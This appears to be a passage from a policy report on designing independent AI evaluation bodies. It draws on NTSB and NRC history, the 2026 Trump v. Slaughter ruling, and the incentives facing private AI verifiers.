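Cybersecurity is a more recent example. In 2015 NIST published guidance on how organizations outside the government should protect sensitive federal information. The Defense Department put the guidance into its contracts and gave suppliers until the end of 2017 to comply. In November 2025 the department also began phasing in a certification requirement. A supplier that refuses loses the business. NIST gained no power from this, since the Defense Department wrote and enforced the contracts.

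Voluntary AI guidance has also started to gain legal weight. Texas's 2025 AI law gives a company a defense against some claims if it substantially follows NIST's guidance on the risks of generative AI, or another recognized framework. Following the guidance is still optional, but a cautious lawyer will recommend it.

A narrow mandate for CAISI wouldn't stop others from requiring its evaluations, because it would bind only CAISI. Congress could forbid federal agencies to make a CAISI evaluation a condition of a contract, but that would also stop them from using good tests when they buy AI. States, insurers and private customers could still demand the tests. A skeptic might do better with a rule requiring agencies to accept equivalent private evaluations, so that no company has to wait for one government laboratory.

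### When the mandate is too narrow

An agency that can only observe may achieve nothing with its warnings, as the mine inspectors at Centralia discovered. Strict limits on how it uses data could make this worse. Suppose a volunteered test shows that a model can help people make a biological weapon, and the developer releases it anyway. Officials who may not use the result would have to prove the danger some other way while people were using the model. They might turn instead to an emergency power with few procedures, which skeptics fear most.

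Fixed definitions also cause trouble in quieter times. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a supercomputer by how many operations it could theoretically perform each second. Ordinary computers soon passed the limit, so the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly to avoid hurting American manufacturers. Eventually the measure became obsolete, and for several years the controls were "ineffective at best", according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*.

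A fixed computing threshold for AI may miss dangerous models as better training methods reduce the computing they need. It may also start to cover small companies as computing gets cheaper, although it was meant for large ones. A cost threshold like the one in SB 1047 would exempt the small companies but miss more of the dangerous models.

The same paper suggests another kind of definition, based on how well officials understand a model. The Toxic Substances Control Act already treats new chemicals differently from those on an official list of familiar ones. If a law covered only unfamiliar AI models, each would drop out once testers understood its abilities and risks. A skeptic should like a category that shrinks as knowledge grows. But someone would have to decide when a model had become familiar, and cautious officials could keep putting that decision off.

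Winter and Bullock also suggest rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs. These could let a narrow body act in an emergency without letting it restrict anything beforehand. But it is hard to define the event precisely enough that officials can't declare it whenever they like. Congress could decide for itself whether the event had occurred by requiring a quick vote before any restriction took effect, although a deadlocked Congress might then fail to act against a real danger.

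## Does independence from politics and industry help?

Independence helps most when it separates the people who test AI models from the people who can restrict those models. Independence from politicians is riskier, because it makes an agency harder to stop as well as harder to misuse. A June 2026 Supreme Court ruling has left Congress much less able to give agencies that independence.

### Independent of whom?

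People who call for an "independent" AI agency may have any of four things in mind.

| Independence from | How it answers the foothold objection | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| The companies it tests | Incumbents have less influence over tests and rules | Access to models and expert recruits become harder to get |
| Elected politicians | A president or minister can't easily turn the agency on opponents | Voters can't easily stop an agency that strays |
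| Any body with power to restrict | A test result doesn't lead straight to a ban | The government acts more slowly against a real danger |
| Whoever pays for it | Nobody can starve it for reporting unwelcome results | Legislators lose their simplest way of closing it |

Independence from industry and independence from politics conflict. A laboratory that relies on companies to volunteer their models could depend less on their goodwill if the law let it demand models, but skeptics want to withhold that kind of compulsory power. Funding involves a similar choice, since an annual vote in the legislature gives politicians influence over the laboratory, while fees give industry influence, as they do in drug review.

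### A board that can only recommend

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the best-known American example of an agency that investigates without regulating. NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board* traces it to a 1926 law that required the Commerce Department, where CAISI now sits, to investigate aircraft accidents. Congress created the board in 1967 and placed it inside the new Department of Transportation. In 1974 Congress removed it from the department, reasoning that investigators had to be completely separate from every other agency. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines and runs air traffic control, is part of the Transportation Department, so investigators would otherwise have been judging their colleagues' mistakes.

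The board can recommend changes to governments and companies but can't order them. The transportation secretary must respond within 90 days to recommendations addressed to the department, but may refuse them. By its 50th anniversary in 2017, the board had made more than 14,500 recommendations, and recipients had acted favorably on more than 80%, according to ISHN, a workplace safety magazine. So warnings can have an effect without legal force, though the mine inspectors' experience at Centralia might suggest otherwise. The percentage overstates the board's influence, however, because it counts a small change to a maintenance manual the same as an expensive national rule, and because the board may avoid proposing things that nobody would accept.

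The NTSB does press for stricter rules. In 2013 it urged states to lower the blood alcohol limit for drivers from 0.08% to 0.05%, and Utah was the first to do so. Around 1970 it began recommending automatic systems that stop trains before they collide. Congress required them on many lines in 2008, the month after a crash killed 25 people in Chatsworth, California. The federal railroad regulator estimated that the systems would cost about 20 times what their safety benefits were worth.

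An AI version of the board would probably campaign too, and people might trust it more because it had no powers of its own to gain. But a second decision-maker who could say no would protect a skeptic. With the trains, that protection lasted almost 40 years and then failed after a disaster.

### The nuclear regulator that no longer had to promote nuclear power

A 1954 law required the Atomic Energy Commission both to promote nuclear power and to keep it safe, and by the early 1970s many critics thought the commission was putting promotion ahead of safety. Congress abolished it in 1974, giving safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and moving research and promotion to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

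Critics of the NRC say that this produced a regulator with no reason to want a reactor built, because officials would take the blame for an accident but get no credit for cheap or clean electricity. President Trump made this case in a May 2025 executive order. He said that between 1954 and 1978 the government authorized 133 reactors that companies went on to finish, but that only two of those authorized since then had entered commercial operation.

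These numbers don't show that the split was to blame. The break comes in 1978, after the NRC had been issuing construction permits for three years. Utilities had sharply cut their orders by then because demand for electricity was growing more slowly and borrowing had become expensive. Licensing had also tightened before the split. In 1971 a federal court made the old commission apply the National Environmental Policy Act properly, which held up permits for more than a year. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 would probably have led any regulator to adopt stricter rules. Safety campaigners such as the Union of Concerned Scientists have long accused the NRC of being too lenient.

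The critics' point about incentives is still plausible, and Congress came to agree with some of it. A 2024 law required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. Trump's order then required the agency to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. In June 2025 Trump fired one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson. If the NRC was too strict, elected politicians took about 50 years to do much about it.

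Like the old commission, the Commerce Department has mixed duties, since it promotes exports of American AI and can also block them. A skeptic might prefer to keep those duties together, because officials who promote an industry have a reason to resist needless restrictions on it. The NTSB is a better model for a split, which would separate testing but keep promotion and enforcement together. Enforcers would then still have to consider what the public loses when a model stays off the market.

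### How independent are the AI laboratories?

Congress separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation in 1974. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI has that kind of independence. UK AISI is part of Britain's technology department, and CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which imposed export controls on Anthropic.

UK AISI and CAISI also depend on companies for access. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it had given UK AISI's testers unpublished details of its safeguards and versions of its models with some protections removed. CAISI's testers found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for users, that together could have let an attacker take control of it. OpenAI says it fixed them within one business day. Voluntary access can evidently be extensive. Companies have a reason to grant it because they get free expert testing, but they decide how much access to give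 and when.

Britain's agreement with OpenAI in July 2025 was likewise voluntary. The next month, about 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a public pledge by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing details of its safety tests. UK AISI had no power to demand the model or the details. In the United States, the help Anthropic promised CAISI in June 2026 brought the two closer but did not make CAISI more independent.

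People move between the laboratories and the companies in both directions:

- Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, left in February 2025 and joined Anthropic soon afterward.
- Jade Leung went from OpenAI to UK AISI, where she became chief technology officer, and in 2025 also became the prime minister's adviser on AI.
- Rishi Sunak, who founded UK AISI as prime minister, took paid advisory roles at Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025.

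None of this proves capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard. It also isn't clear which way such moves would push policy. An evaluator who hopes for a job at a leading laboratory may go easy on it, but Winfree complained that Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, had brought too much fear of AI into government. A ban on joining a tested company for a year or two after leaving would reduce the temptation, but it would also make hiring harder for agencies that already pay far less than industry.

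### What *Trump v. Slaughter* leaves of independent agencies

For 90 years Congress could bar the president from firing the heads of some federal agencies without a reason such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court approved this in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor*, a case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners without claiming any such reason, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

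The Supreme Court ruled against Slaughter by six votes to three on June 29, 2026. *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) holds that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so he must be able to fire at will anyone who exercises it for him. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, pointed to the FTC's powers to make binding rules, decide cases against companies and sue for penalties. The Court overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that the majority was unsettling more than a century of law and practice.

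The ruling almost certainly means that Congress can't create an AI licensing commission whose members the president can't fire at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that on the same day, the Court upheld job protections for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, because of its "distinct historical tradition". An AI agency would have no comparable history. The Court left open whether Congress can protect the jobs of judges on specialized courts such as the Tax Court, or of lower-ranking officers whom agency heads appoint. The Congressional Research Service adds that the decision may affect civil service protections, which matter to an evaluator who has to report a result that the White House doesn't want to hear.

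The exception most relevant to an evaluation body is for agencies with no executive power. Roberts wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", and he contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature". The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, already works this way. Its head serves a 15-year term, and the president cannot fire him.

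A testing laboratory on that model would suit a skeptic well. The president couldn't direct it, and Congress couldn't give it licensing power without ending that protection, because licensing is an executive power. That constitutional barrier would be stronger than a promise in a statute. But the laboratory would have to rely on companies volunteering their models, since a power to demand them might count as executive. It would also need the intelligence agencies to share secrets, which a president could forbid. Congress could still stop its funding, as it did with the Office of Technology Assessment.

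### The NTSB after the ruling

The scope of this exception is uncertain. Trump fired the NTSB's vice chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that experts could not remember anyone ever being fired from the board. Brown sued, arguing that the board's members did not exercise substantial executive power. In March 2026, John DeLeeuw, a former American Airlines executive, took Brown's seat (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Brown v. Deleeuw*). Earlier that month, the administration had fired a second member, the Republican Todd Inman. Fortune (2026) reported that Inman called his firing "a political hit job" and denied the White House's allegations against him.

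On October 31 a federal judge dismissed Brown's case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump*, the judge held that, after *Slaughter*, NTSB members exercise executive power and Congress can't protect them from removal. So the agency that Congress separated from the Transportation Department to keep its investigations impartial is now open to presidential control, and an airline executive holds one of its seats. The law would no longer stop a president from firing members for blaming a company the president favored, though this doesn't show that the board's findings have become biased.

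The NTSB can issue subpoenas and hears appeals from pilots who lose their licenses. An AI laboratory without such powers would look more like an aid to Congress, so it might do better in court. The ruling in Brown's case also came only from a trial court. *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026) reports that in November a federal appeals court was weighing the removal of members of two other obscure boards.

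### When the safeguard goes and the power stays

*Slaughter* also shows that a court can undo one side of a bargain over an agency. Congress gave the FTC wide powers on the understanding that no president would control it. The Court ended the FTC's protection from presidential control but left its powers in place. In a concurring opinion, Justice Neil Gorsuch asked whether Congress would have delegated so much power if it had known this would happen. According to the Congressional Research Service, he thought Congress might need a majority large enough to override a veto to take the powers back.

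A skeptic might agree to an AI agency because it is independent, only for a court to strike down that independence and leave the agency in place. The usual remedy is a clause stating that if a court strikes down one part of a law, another part also becomes void. An AI statute could end any power the agency has to demand information or punish companies if a court struck down its protection from the president. Without such a clause, courts generally try to save as much of a law as they can.

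Congress can also slow an agency down without protecting anyone's job. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring an agency to have a minimum number of members, or a supermajority vote, before it acts. Suppose a five-member AI board had three members from the president's party and needed four votes to impose any duty on a developer. At least one member from outside the party would have to agree. This rule works only if the president can't replace that member with a nominal outsider, so the Senate would have to examine nominees carefully. The rule would also let two members block a response to a real emergency.

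None of this would have made much difference to Anthropic in June 2026, because the officials who restricted its models worked in an ordinary department and had never had protection from the president.

### Who licenses the verifiers?

The private alternative to a government agency is an independent verification organization, the kind Stout criticizes. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* describes a version in which developers could voluntarily seek a certificate from a licensed verifier. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model.

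This would put some distance between a developer and the White House, and competing verifiers might find better tests than a single laboratory would. But Stout's objection is serious, because whoever grants and revokes the verifiers' licenses has power over everyone who depends on them. California's SB 813, a bill that stalled in 2025, originally gave this role to the state's attorney general, an elected politician.

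In American accounting, a private system of checking led to a new public regulator after the checkers failed. Auditors mostly supervised themselves until the early 2000s, when Enron and WorldCom collapsed after Arthur Andersen had approved their misleading accounts. In 2002 Congress created a board to register, inspect and punish the firms that audit public companies. This is an outcome feared in the foothold objection, though it came after a scandal and the fraud was real.

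The auditors had difficulty partly because their clients paid them, and AI verifiers would have the same problem. Let F be the future fees that a verifier loses if it fails a client, V the value of its license, and d the chance that officials catch it passing an unsafe model and revoke the license. The verifier profits from leniency if F > dV. Suppose F is $5 million and V is $50 million. Officials would then have to catch more than 10% of bad certificates to make leniency unprofitable. To do that, they would need their own evaluators and access to the same models. Private verification would therefore reduce how much testing the government does, but the government would still need people who know how to test.

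The arrangement works better where the tests are routine. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration recognizes about 20 private laboratories that certify electrical and other equipment, and manufacturers can choose among them. Officials can check these laboratories against published standards for things like insulation. Nobody has an equally settled test for whether a model will help an amateur make a biological weapon. Officials licensing AI verifiers would therefore have to rely much more on judgment, which would give companies more reason to lobby them.

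A certificate can also become compulsory in practice. If the protection from lawsuits is valuable enough, or insurers insist on a certificate, no large developer will release a model without one. Models would then in effect be licensed by private bodies whose authority a public official could withdraw. After *Slaughter*, a federal official with that power would answer to the president. Congress could spread the risk by letting several states license verifiers and accepting certificates from any licensed verifier, but verifiers might then gather in the state with the weakest supervision, which the companies that pay them would probably prefer.
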